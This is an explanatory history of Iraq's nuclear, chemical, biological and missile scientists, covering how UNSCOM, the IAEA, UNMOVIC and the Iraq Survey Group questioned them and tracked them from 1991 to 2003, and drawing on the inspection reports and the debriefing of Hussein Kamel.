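# Iraqi weapons scientists under UN inspections and after the 2003 invasion

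## Who were Iraq's weapons scientists, and who inspected Iraq?

Iraq's weapons scientists were the researchers, engineers, technicians and managers who worked on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles for Saddam Hussein's government, mostly during the 1980s. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up these weapons and sent inspectors to make sure it did. The inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 to March 2003, when American and British forces invaded to remove the weapons they believed Iraq still had. Much of the inspectors' job was finding the people behind the programs and getting them to talk.

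The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a US-led body that took over the search for weapons after the invasion, ran dozens of missions without finding any significant stocks, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by its head, Charles Duelfer. (The DCI was the US Director of Central Intelligence.) The group also found no active program to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Missiles were a partial exception, because Iraq had kept building the short-range ones the UN allowed and had extended the range of two models past the limit. For much of this period, then, inspectors were questioning people about weapons that no longer existed, without being able to confirm that they were gone.

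### The programs before 1991

Iraq's first weapons program was chemical. The Ministry of Defence set up a small laboratory in 1971, and large-scale production began in 1981, when Iraq faced defeat by Iran's much larger forces. The fullest account from the inspectors' side is *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN commissions that inspected Iraq. The chemical program was called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, which was a good cover because Iraq needed pesticides and making them takes much the same equipment and raw materials. By Iraq's own count, the program produced about 3,850 tons of mustard gas and the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX. Its staff filled some 130,000 munitions, and Iraqi forces used more than 101,000 of them in combat.

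The missile program also grew out of the war with Iran. Iraq's imported Scud missiles had a range of 300 km, too short to reach Tehran, while Iranian missiles could hit Baghdad. In 1986 a group of engineers began working to extend the Scud's range by making the warhead lighter and adding fuel. In about a year they had a missile, the Al Hussein, that flew more than 600 km. At first they used up two or three Scuds to build each one. Iraq fired 189 Al Husseins at Tehran and other Iranian cities between February and April 1988.

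The biological program was the smallest and most secret of these efforts. It restarted in 1985 with a small group at the main chemical weapons complex and moved in 1987 to the Technical Research Centre, a branch of the intelligence service at Salman Pak near Baghdad. The scientists there worked mainly on anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin. In 1988 Iraq built a dedicated production plant in the desert, Al Hakam, in less than a year and without foreign contractors. Coalition planners did not know what the plant was, so they did not bomb it in 1991.

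UNMOVIC had no authority over nuclear matters and left them out of its history. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a briefing for the US Congress, likened the nuclear program to the Manhattan Project. Iraq's program employed thousands of scientists, who explored many routes to weapons-grade material but never produced any. By 1991 they had a crude weapon design and a crash plan to divert highly enriched uranium under international safeguards.

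Most of these people worked at two institutions. The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission conducted nuclear research. The Military Industrialization Commission was a group of state companies that made everything from rifle cartridges to missiles, headed from 1987 by Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. The Iraq Survey Group's *Addendums to the Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI* (2005) describe how Kamel's commission absorbed the chemical program, the research center that housed the biological program and, in 1988, the nuclear weapons project, code-named Petrochemical Project No. 3. By 1990, after a merger with the civilian industry ministries, Kamel's organization supervised more than 100 establishments, of which about 35 worked directly on arms. Most of them also made conventional weapons or civilian goods, and the weapons programs borrowed freely from all of them. This later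 made it hard to distinguish weapons scientists from engineers at factories that had once machined a part for those programs.

Iraq built this workforce deliberately. From the mid-1970s it sent large numbers of students abroad for degrees in fields its military industries needed, then recruited the most talented. UNMOVIC counted more than 2,000 people directly involved in the three non-nuclear programs. It reported that recruits gained social standing, further study abroad and exemption from regular service during the war with Iran. One manager began as an army officer, trained abroad and became a researcher, then rose from head of a department in a research branch of intelligence to director of an establishment, head of a weapons program and deputy minister.

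Some scientists did not join the weapons programs willingly. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam had Ja'far Dhia Ja'far, who led the nuclear weapons program, jailed until he agreed to work on the bomb. Duelfer, who had known many of the senior experts since the 1990s, thought that some had served enthusiastically while others had had few options.

### Resolution 687 and the four inspecting bodies

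On 3 April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* (1991). Iraq had to accept, unconditionally, the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of four groups of things:

- all chemical and biological weapons, with their stocks of agents and components
- all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km
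- all nuclear weapons and material usable in them
- the facilities for research, development, production and support behind all of these

Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. It also had to accept long-term monitoring afterwards. The ban on buying Iraqi exports, above all oil, would lapse only once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything on the disarmament list.

That list does not include people. The Council banned other states from supplying Iraq with personnel for training or technical support in weapons work, but it did not require Iraq to dismiss, register or retrain its own experts. A separate exchange of letters between the UN and Iraq in May 1991 gave inspectors the right to interview these experts, copy records, take samples and photograph whatever they liked.

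The dates and mandates below come from UNMOVIC, Squassoni and the Iraq Survey Group.

| Body | At work in Iraq | Task | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) | June 1991 to December 1998 | Biological and chemical weapons, missiles above 150 km | Rolf Ekeus, then Richard Butler |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | May 1991 to December 1998; November 2002 to March 2003 | Nuclear program | Hans Blix, then Mohamed ElBaradei |
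| UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) | November 2002 to March 2003 (created December 1999) | Same fields as UNSCOM | Hans Blix |
| Iraq Survey Group (ISG) | From June 2003 | Establish what had become of the weapons and programs | David Kay, then Charles Duelfer |

UNSCOM had to develop its own inspection methods, because no international body had ever inspected a country for biological weapons or missiles, and the treaty that would set up chemical inspections was still under negotiation. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, which, as UNMOVIC later conceded, made it hard to show that those experts answered only to the UN. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq had no inspectors for almost four years. Before inspections resumed, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC,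 whose inspectors were nearly all UN employees. UNMOVIC's mandate, quoted in its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), was to settle the "unresolved disarmament issues", and it had less than four months in Iraq to do so.

Unlike the UN inspectors, the ISG worked under military command in an occupied country, and it could question people the coalition was holding in jail.

The inspectors dealt with Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, an office the government created under the Military Industrialization Commission. So the officials who controlled access to the experts belonged to the organization that employed most of the experts.

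### The secret destruction of 1991

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, covered only part of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied any biological program, according to UNSCOM's chronology of events. In late June, inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, machines Iraq had been using to enrich uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them back. Saddam's government had not expected the UN to be so persistent. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam decided over that summer to get rid of the remaining stocks because he wanted the sanctions lifted more than he wanted the weapons. His officials had much of the undeclared material secretly blown up, melted down or buried instead of handing it to the inspectors.

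This unilateral destruction broke the resolution, which called for destruction under international supervision. Iraq admitted in 1992 that it had destroyed 85 missiles and over 500 tons of missile fuel that it had never declared. It later said it had also destroyed its entire stock of VX and the VX records. In a November 1997 letter to the Security Council, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces in part, Iraq wrote that the destruction "was carried out entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen a need to prove it.

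The inspectors' method could not cope with that. For each type of weapon, they tried to subtract what Iraq had fired, lost or destroyed from what it had made or imported. Any gap could mean that Iraq had hidden weapons or that it had destroyed them in the desert. Where the debris was good enough, the inspectors could close the gap without Iraqi help. They dug up missile wreckage, matched serial numbers against the supplier's list, and by 1997 had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds that Iraq had imported. They could not trace fuel this way because it has no serial numbers. In UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), its closing account to the Security Council, the 500 tons of propellant were still unresolved. About 500 aerial bombs, of a type that Iraq had filled with chemical and biological agents, were also unresolved because too little was left of them to count.

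In cases like these, the people who had ordered or carried out the destruction were among the few sources left. UNSCOM named interviews as one of its five main kinds of work, but it held that documents were the best hope of a full picture, and it was sure that Iraq still had them. That suspicion was reasonable, since Iraqi officials had more than once produced papers after swearing that none existed. Inspectors had therefore learned to distrust scientists who said "we destroyed it and kept no records." That answer seems to have been broadly true, at least for chemical weapons. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had declared the vast majority of the chemical munitions left in 1991 and had destroyed them under supervision, though the secret destruction left doubts about the rest that nobody could remove.

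### Keeping the experts

Saddam gave up his weapons stocks, but the Iraq Survey Group judged that his regime's guiding aim was to "sustain the intellectual capacity achieved over so many years" and to be able to produce weapons again quickly once sanctions ended. Much of the evidence for this comes from interrogations of jailed officials, and Duelfer warned that Saddam's orders were often implicit and left no written record. The experts' job histories are easier to check than the regime's intentions.

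Most of them stayed on the state payroll. Smallwood and Liimatainen, in *Securing WMD Expertise*, give the example of the Tariq company, a chemical firm within the Military Industrialization Commission that officially made pesticides. There is little sign that it produced chemical weapons in the years just before 2003, yet many of Iraq's known chemical weapons experts still worked there, with civil service rank and salary. Others sat in the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, in ministries and in universities, until the occupation authorities broke up the two commissions in 2003. (One of the two authors directed an American program for these scientists in Baghdad, so he knew many of them, and he also had a stake in their mattering.)

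In the early 1990s Saddam also introduced the law of scientific patronage, which gave key scientists cash twice a year, disguised as academic grants, when sanctions had made their salaries nearly worthless. The payments continued until the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) recovered a list of 136 intended beneficiaries and linked 48 of them, about a third, to the pre-1991 weapons programs. The other 88 may include weapons experts whom the ISG failed to identify, but the list is also consistent with an effort to keep scientists in general from leaving. It shows that the regime paid to keep weapons experts, but is weaker evidence that the scheme existed only for them.

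Although Iraq kept weapons experts on the payroll, the ISG thought that twelve years away from weapons work had probably eroded their skills, and many had moved into other jobs.

### Why people mattered apart from equipment

In 1994 an Iraqi minister asked, "Why do you Americans always attack buildings?" The Iraq Survey Group retold the question to make the point that the Iraqis would move machinery out before the bombs fell, a point that applies even more to the scientists' skills.

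A weapons program depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Iraq's chemists got the basic methods for making nerve agents from patents, journals, conferences and courses abroad. UNMOVIC noted that they could not find details there such as reaction rates, the right combinations of catalysts, equipment specifications and how to move from a flask to a factory. They had to work these out in the laboratory. Some of the results can be recorded in a notebook, but the feel for what goes wrong in a batch mostly stays with the people who ran it, and inspectors cannot confiscate or seal it.

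The missile engineers are the clearest case. Some of those who extended the Scud's range in a year had learned their craft on a smaller rocket developed jointly with a foreign firm. After 1991 the UN let Iraq keep missiles with a range below 150 km, so Iraq also kept its engineering teams. After the inspectors left, these teams developed two new missiles, the Al Samoud-2 and the Al Fatah, in what UNMOVIC called a relatively short time. UNMOVIC attributed this to accumulated experience and parts bought illegally abroad. The engineers' know-how was of limited use without imports, because after three decades of missile work Iraq still could not make its own gyroscopes or a complete liquid-fuel engine.

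Smallwood and Liimatainen argue that the ingredients of many chemical and biological weapons are so common that controlling expertise is the best hope of stopping their spread, since someone with the skill can replace a seized stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group was less worried about Iraq's experts as a group, and expected their dangerous skills to keep fading. But it thought that one or two people with the right skills could make a significant difference to a weapons effort. Such people were a small minority of the thousands who had worked in the programs.

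## What did inspectors learn from the scientists between 1991 and 1998?

Iraq's weapons experts told the inspectors a great deal about how their programs had worked, but usually only after the inspectors had evidence from other sources. Iraq made its two biggest admissions in the summer of 1995, first that it had produced biological agents for weapons and then that it had loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. Both times, Iraq's leaders decided when the scientists could talk.

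### How inspectors questioned people

UNSCOM and the IAEA started from Iraq's written declarations and questioned people to check whether the declarations were accurate. Rolf Ekeus headed UNSCOM until 1997. In *Rolf Ekeus* (Krasno, 1998), an interview for a Yale oral history of the UN, he said he had expected to check the figures of a government that wanted to cooperate, but soon found that "the declarations were all false".

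Much of the questioning took place during site visits. Inspectors arrived at a factory or laboratory, often without notice, and asked the staff what the equipment was for. Iraqi minders followed every team. Ekeus described how they watched which road the convoy took and which specialists were aboard, then warned the facilities ahead. From late 1994 UNSCOM also had a biological team living in Baghdad. In April 1995 it reported, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), that its biological monitoring covered some 80 sites, and that interviews with key staff there were a routine task alongside sampling, inventories and cameras. (UNSCOM's reports to the Security Council that year all had this title, so only the month tells them apart.)

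Formal interviews were longer and planned in advance, and Iraqi officials normally sat in, so scientists had to assume that the government would learn everything they said. *Meeting between UN Biological Inspectors and Iraqi Officials Including Dr. Rihab Taha* (1993), a captured Iraqi record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, documents one such session. Taha, a microbiologist who had run the work on biological agents, discussed the program's history with inspectors while other officials were present.

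UNSCOM also held technical talks with whole teams of Iraqi experts. In July 1995 its inspectors went through a draft of Iraq's biological declaration with the Iraqi staff, pointed out what was missing or contradictory, and advised them not to submit it. In early 1998 the two sides held three "technical evaluation meetings" on missile warheads, VX and the biological program. The last ran for eight days in Vienna (United Nations, 1998), and the experts' conclusions were unanimous. Such talks gave inspectors access to the people who knew the answers, but they also let the Iraqi experts hear what their colleagues said and keep the story consistent.

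Inspectors asked the same questions repeatedly because Iraqi accounts were often inconsistent. For example, Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that bombing had destroyed four filling machines at Salman Pak, which were of a type that can load bacteria into munitions. They had earlier declared that they moved all the equipment out before the air war and lost none of it.

Evidence from suppliers and defectors was a better check. UNSCOM asked governments for access to companies that had sold equipment to Iraq, so that it could interview their managers. It kept the companies' names secret, even from the US Congress, which wanted to publish them, because Ekeus expected exposed suppliers to stop talking. Defectors also helped, though many could not read a map. Ekeus recalled asking one defector about the distance driven after a turn and being told it was two hundred meters, or maybe a thousand. But a name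 that a defector mentioned in passing could be decisive for analysts who already had the other information they needed.

### The biological program: four years of denial

Until July 1995, Iraq said it had never had a biological weapons program. It admitted only to basic military research at Salman Pak, by ten people who had written ten papers. Officials said the desert plant at Al Hakam made animal feed from single-cell protein.

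Taha did much of the explaining, and for a while she convinced inspectors. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, cites an inspection report from around 1994 which concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons because it lacked proper containment. The inspectors also thought that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities. Both conclusions were wrong. According to the chronology, biological monitoring started poorly partly because of this report and partly because Taha consistently failed to report all the sites and equipment that Iraq had to declare.

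Nobody at Al Hakam confessed, but inspectors became suspicious because its double fence, distance from any farmer and large animal cages did not fit a feed plant. When Ekeus's team asked for the building plans, the Iraqis handed over drawings of the walls, floor and ceiling but said they had lost the page showing the ventilation system. That page mattered because a building for dangerous microbes needs distinctive ventilation that traps them before the air leaves. The inspectors separately learned that Iraq had imported expensive high-efficiency air filters, which Iraqi officials said their farmers needed because of the smell of the cows.

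Foreign suppliers then contradicted the Iraqis. One potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar filter system for a laboratory building at Al Hakam. Another confirmed that Iraq had tried to buy virulent strains of anthrax. Iraq denied both claims. Suppliers could tell inspectors little about the plant's construction because Iraq had kept them away from it. According to the United Nations (2005), Iraq did so because foreign contractors at its chemical weapons complex at Samarra had seen enough to expose that site's purpose.

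The best evidence was growth media, the nutrient mixtures used to grow bacteria. UNSCOM found that an Iraqi purchasing office had imported nearly 39,000 kg of it in 1988. Iraq said it was for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but hospitals used less than 200 kg a year by Iraq's own figures. At that rate the purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four to five years. Hospitals buy media in packages of up to 1 kg because it spoils once opened. The imported media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, and the types suited anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

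Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. (The Trench's later *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* gives 42 tons imported and 20 missing.) Iraqi officials said they had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them, along with all the records, after the Gulf War. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals that lost theirs. When UNSCOM asked for proof of delivery, Iraq produced documents and then admitted it had "recreated" them.

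Each explanation in these exchanges committed Iraq to claims about hospital demand, packaging or deliveries that inspectors could compare with other records. By June 1995 UNSCOM had more papers from supplier governments. In that month's report, also published as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it concluded that there was a high risk Iraq had used the materials to make biological weapons agents, although neither Taha nor any member of her team had admitted anything.

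### July and August 1995

Iraq made its first admission as part of a bargain. In late May Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told Ekeus that Iraq would address the biological issue in late June if it saw a real prospect that the Security Council would lift sanctions. To that end, Aziz wanted the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. Ekeus refused to close them but reported that Iraq had done most of what the Council required on chemical weapons and missiles. Aziz decided that this was positive enough. On 1 July Iraqi officials admitted in a short oral presentation that Iraq had run an offensive biological program, which had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They denied putting either agent into weapons.

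According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma*, the leadership faced a problem because further revelations made the Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. A captured record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995), shows that Saddam himself discussed the biological file with his advisers that February, including how Ekeus might interpret it.

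The inspectors did not believe the denial. The draft declaration they reviewed in July consistently left out anything that would point to filled weapons or a link to the military. They also suspected that the Iraqis had adjusted the production figures to appear to account for the missing growth media. Iraq ignored their advice and formally submitted much the same account on 4 August. It was also threatening to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions.

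Then Hussein Kamel left. Saddam's son-in-law, who had supervised most of the weapons programs, departed from Baghdad on 7 August and received asylum in Jordan. UNSCOM's October report, again United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), sets out what followed:

| Date in August 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Amer Rashid, the oil minister, invites Ekeus back and blames Kamel for hiding information |
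| 14 | Aziz withdraws the 31 August deadline |
| 17 | Iraq disowns its two-week-old declaration and admits to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 | Rashid directs Ekeus to a farm, where inspectors find boxes of documents in a locked chicken house |
| 22 | Ekeus questions Kamel in Amman |

Iraq therefore admitted weaponization five days before UNSCOM spoke to Kamel. His defection prompted the admission, but nothing he told UNSCOM could have. Presumably Iraq's leaders expected him to reveal the weaponization and wanted to disclose it first.

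Rashid and Aziz now claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to conceal information, even from the two of them. It is believable that Kamel gave the staff such orders, and it would explain four years of identical denials. The claim that the leadership didn't know is hard to reconcile with Saddam's own meeting on the biological file six months earlier, though the meeting does not prove that everyone present knew about the filled warheads.

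The farm had well over half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear program, along with microfiches, videotapes and prohibited components. Iraq had insisted for years that it had destroyed all such records. Officials now said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of the weapons sites to pack their most important papers, chiefly on production technology, and hand them to the security services, without written orders or receipts. The United Nations (1995) later reported that the admissions and the farm documents had greatly sped up UNSCOM's work, which would otherwise have required many more inspections and inquiries abroad.

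### What the scientists added once they could talk

A team of biological experts reached Baghdad on 22 August, and the Iraqis now gave them a history of the program. The Iraqis described recruiting staff in 1985, growing the first anthrax in small laboratory fermenters and testing agents on sheep, donkeys, monkeys and dogs. They reported making about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax at Al Hakam in 1990. The old story was evidently partly true, since the program did have a staff of ten at the end of 1985.

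No supplier could have provided such an account, and it was the clearest contribution that questioning made to the biological case. UNSCOM warned the Council, however, that the whole history rested on Iraqi statements it could not vouch for.

The caution was justified. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the people involved decided in 1995 not to disclose where they had moved and destroyed their bulk agent. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Taha told only American interrogators, after the invasion, where her team had dumped its anthrax. The program's early years are also unclear. Iraq said that nothing happened between 1978 and the early 1980s, and that work resumed in 1985. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* says that Taha joined in 1980 and that four senior managers went to prison in 1984 for making too little progress. The Iraq Survey Group thought the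 1985 work might have continued the research of the 1970s, but Taha denied this. Smithson argues in *Germ Gambits* that a full history is now impossible because key documents have vanished and the participants have died, disappeared or stopped talking.

The Iraqis had been talking to inspectors about chemical weapons and missiles all along. In June 1995 UNSCOM was confident that it had a good overall picture of the chemical program, and it expected the remaining missile questions to change little. Both judgments proved wrong within three months. Iraq had declared that its work on VX lasted from April 1987 to September 1988 and never left the laboratory. UNSCOM used the farm papers to date the program from at least May 1985 to December 1990, and concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraqi officials also admitted to building their own Scud-type engines, which they had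 hidden by inflating the number of missiles they claimed to have destroyed in secret.

At the chemical talks that September, the Iraqis first insisted that their March declaration was complete, and admitted its shortcomings only when inspectors confronted them with the new papers. UNSCOM said that the missile experts, too, mostly gave new information only when it was clear that the inspectors already had it from someone else.

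Iraq's ambassador to the UN often said that UNSCOM had found nothing by itself and owed everything to the Iraqi government. Ekeus, who had UNSCOM's record to defend, estimated that Iraq had volunteered information on about a quarter of its missile program, 60 to 75 percent of its chemical weapons, and none of its biological or nuclear weapons. His percentages are rough, but the written record supports his claim that Iraq volunteered nothing about its biological or nuclear weapons. He called paperwork "decisive".

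### Hussein Kamel's debriefing

Ekeus met Kamel on the evening of 22 August with Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, and Nikita Smidovich, a senior UNSCOM inspector. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records the conversation.

Kamel mostly confirmed what the inspectors put to him about biological weapons. Ekeus asked whether there had been any missile warheads. Kamel said very few, then agreed when Ekeus suggested 25. Iraq had given Ekeus the same number five days earlier, so Kamel's answer added little. He also said he did not remember medical terms. Kamel had been the programs' political boss, and he knew more about their chain of command than about the biological work itself.

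Most importantly, when asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents, Kamel replied that "nothing remained". He said that no missiles were left either, only blueprints and production molds. The Iraq Survey Group found no stocks after the invasion, which suggests that he was broadly right. In 1995, though, the inspectors could not confirm his account. Kamel contradicted himself on whether the destruction had come before or after they arrived, and Smidovich objected that the inspectors could find no traces of it.

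Other answers were wrong. When Zifferero mentioned the crash plan for a bomb, which Iraq had by then acknowledged, Kamel said it was untrue. He said that Iraq had never flight-tested chemical or biological warheads, then conceded that there might have been a chemical test he had forgotten. Within weeks, Iraq admitted to three. Kamel also had reasons to slant his account. He told the inspectors that he had wanted to disclose everything so that Iraq could return to normal, and he told Fischer in a Time interview, *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, that he had left in the interests of the country. Time judged that he was almost certainly not telling the truth when he denied having met the CIA.

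Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996, and members of his clan killed him within days. Any scientist thinking of talking freely would have known about it.

### The nuclear program

The IAEA had an easier start because it found evidence early. After inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutrons in June 1991, defectors told them where to look for papers in central Baghdad. The team that went there in September found weapon designs and data on uranium enrichment. Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors from leaving for several days and took back some of the documents, but Iraq could no longer plausibly deny having had a weapons program.

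Much of the inspectors' later work was reconstructing how Iraq had tried to enrich uranium. Ja'far Dhia Ja'far's team had separated uranium with electromagnets, and a group under Mahdi Obeidi had built gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. IAEA inspectors went through this work with the scientists and checked their answers against captured papers, equipment and information from suppliers. The German company Interatom, for example, admitted that it had been building a plant to manufacture centrifuges.

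The Iraqi engineers described the centrifuges in detail but lied about where they had developed them. They named Tuwaitha, the well-known nuclear center that the coalition had already bombed, when the real site was Rashdiya, north of Baghdad. The only reason Zifferero could think of was that they feared inspectors would demolish Rashdiya. Kamel said hiding sites was the strategy. Obeidi also buried centrifuge parts and drawings in his garden and revealed them only in 2003.

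The team withheld papers as well. According to an IAEA report that the United Nations (1995) circulated, Iraqi officials said that few records existed from after the invasion of Kuwait because the invasion had nearly halted the Atomic Energy Commission's work. They said the centrifuge papers were missing because that project had not belonged to Ja'far's organization and someone else had handled its files. After Kamel left, Iraq turned over hundreds of thousands of pages on the post-invasion work and the centrifuge project.

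Ja'far later said that the scientists had followed principles laid down by Aziz to limit the damage to Iraq's credibility, and that "one cover-up led to another". Milan's *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes this explanation from Gudrun Harrer's history of the nuclear inspections. It is convenient for a man who took part, but it fits the sequence of events, since Iraq kept having to replace declarations that it had called complete.

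The nuclear experts gave the IAEA a largely accurate technical account. They lied most about things Iraq still wanted to keep, such as a usable building and written know-how. Lying about an electromagnet's design would have gained them little, because the inspectors had already seen the machines.

### The 1997 fight over access to people

The documents found at the chicken farm changed whom UNSCOM needed to question. If the security services had collected them in 1991, their officers knew more than the scientists about what was still hidden. Kamel had also said that the Special Guards, who protected Saddam, were hiding two missile launchers and computer disks of nuclear information. UNSCOM therefore turned more of its inquiries toward Saddam's protectors, and the disputes over access became more serious.

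In June 1997, after Iraq had turned inspectors away from several sites, the Security Council passed Resolution 1115. It demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any officials or others under the Iraqi government's authority whom UNSCOM wanted to interview. The Council also suspended its regular reviews of sanctions until UNSCOM reported again in October and threatened further measures against the officials responsible.

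Resolution 1134, of 23 October, repeated the demand and specified the threatened penalty, a ban on foreign travel for officials who obstructed inspections. Five Council members abstained, including France, Russia and China. Within a week Iraq announced that it would no longer accept American inspectors. The Council responded on 12 November by unanimously adopting Resolution 1137, which imposed the travel ban. The ban was to end once UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was giving full access to sites, records and people.

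None of the three resolutions required Iraqi officials to leave the room during interviews. The Council first gave inspectors an explicit right to private interviews in Resolution 1441, in 2002. A travel ban punished a few officials for obstruction but left the scientists being interviewed as exposed to Saddam's government as before.

### The spying complaint

Throughout these disputes, Saddam's government accused UNSCOM of spying for foreign powers. Some of the facts behind the charge were never secret. When Ekeus first asked governments for intelligence on Iraq's weapons, only the United States answered. UNSCOM relied on American U-2 aircraft for high-altitude photographs, and most of its experts were on loan from governments. Ekeus also acknowledged that much of the early intelligence was presented in a way meant to steer inspectors in a certain direction.

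Ekeus rejected the accusation in February 1998. He said every inspector signed an undertaking to report only to the chairman and take no instructions from any government, and needed the chairman's permission to share findings with national authorities. He thought intelligence officers tended to stand out because nobody could pass as a chemical weapons specialist without a career in laboratories. He conceded that a planted agent might tell his bosses "some stories" but did not consider this serious spying. In his view, Iraq's real purpose was to undercut UNSCOM and gain a say over which sites it inspected.

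He may have been right about the purpose, but the accusation had substance. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams for three years and used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. A signed undertaking could not prevent this if a government was willing to deceive UNSCOM as well as Iraq.

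The eavesdropping mattered for the questioning of people in 1997 and 1998. An inspector had a legitimate reason to ask a security officer which unit had moved a box of documents, and by what route, but the answer could also help a foreign government find Saddam. The eavesdropping does not make Iraq's earlier lies any more excusable, since Iraq began denying that it had a biological program in 1991, years before the eavesdropping started.

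## How did inspectors find out who had worked on the weapons?

When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they had thousands of names in their files but knew little about what those people had done over the previous four years. They asked the Iraqi government to identify its own experts, and then had to decide how much to trust the answer.

In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) gave the Security Council two reasons for wanting the names of people who had worked in the weapons programs. They could fill gaps where documents were missing, and it would be useful to learn that they now had peaceful jobs. These purposes call for different lists, because an engineer who retired in 1991 may be an excellent witness to the old programs, but anyone checking for new ones needs to know where the working engineers are today.

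### The names inspectors already had

UNSCOM had built its own files in the 1990s from interviews, documents and other sources. By Blix's count, they held more than 3,500 names linked to the biological, chemical and missile programs. Iraq's declarations on its past programs also named many participants. Every six months, Iraq had to submit details of the staff at monitored sites, which inspectors could check when they visited.

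Governments supplied more names. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the war, the British gave inspectors a database of about 6,000 names. In January 2003 John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that information on people involved in weapons work after 1991 was limited. Inspections had resumed about seven weeks earlier, and Britain was still preparing a shortlist of the people most worth interviewing.

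Such lists are hard to combine because Arabic names can be spelled in several ways in English, so one person can easily be listed as two. Matching people by workplace is no more reliable, because many sites changed their names over the years. UNMOVIC gives the example of Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, which was known as the Samarra site and Project 922, among other names.

### The request under Resolution 1441

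Resolution 1441, which the Security Council passed in November 2002, gave inspectors the right to the names. Paragraph 7 required Iraq to identify everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on its nuclear, biological, chemical and ballistic missile programs. Blix requested the list on 12 December in a letter to General Amir al-Saadi, the government's liaison with the inspectors.

Taken literally, "everyone" meant many thousands of people, including the cleaners at every weapons plant. Dawn's *Iraq drafting requested list of scientists* quotes Hiro Ueki, the inspectors' spokesman in Baghdad, as telling reporters that the list should run "from the top down to the level of scientists and engineers".

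The National Monitoring Directorate delivered the list on 28 December. It had over 500 names across the four fields, according to an IAEA press statement (2002). About 400 were for the three fields that UNMOVIC covered. In January Blix compared this figure unfavorably with UNSCOM's 3,500, and Iraq added about 80 names after he raised the matter in Baghdad.

UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) makes the more specific complaint that the December list left out some people whom Iraq had named in earlier declarations. UNMOVIC could establish this by comparing the list with those declarations, without relying on its own files or foreign intelligence.

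In *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Aldouri (2003), forwarded a reply from the foreign minister, Naji Sabri. Sabri wrote that the 400 names matched an organizational chart of the old programs that UNMOVIC had requested. He said UNSCOM's longer list also included drivers, porters, gardeners, guards and office staff who had nothing to do with the programs.

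Sabri had a point, since Ueki had publicly set the limit at scientists and engineers. But support staff can be useful witnesses. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's history of the weapons programs, reports that inspectors learned about Iraq's imports by interviewing everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had carried the goods. A driver who took bombs into the desert in 1991 might remember where they went.

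### The missing chemists

Sabri's defense was weakest for the chemical program. Iraq listed fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for the whole program, while UNMOVIC's databases had over 325 people for the Muthanna State Establishment alone, the main production complex near Samarra. These people had researched chemical weapons or held responsible positions in making the agents, so UNMOVIC's higher count did not come from including gardeners. Iraq's list left out at least 195 people of some importance.

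UNMOVIC set out this comparison in a working document dated 6 March 2003. Iraq sent 183 more names on 14 March, according to a joint IAEA and UNMOVIC press statement the next day (IAEA, 2003). Even if all of them were new, Iraq had listed fewer than 315 people for the entire program, fewer than UNMOVIC's figure for one site.

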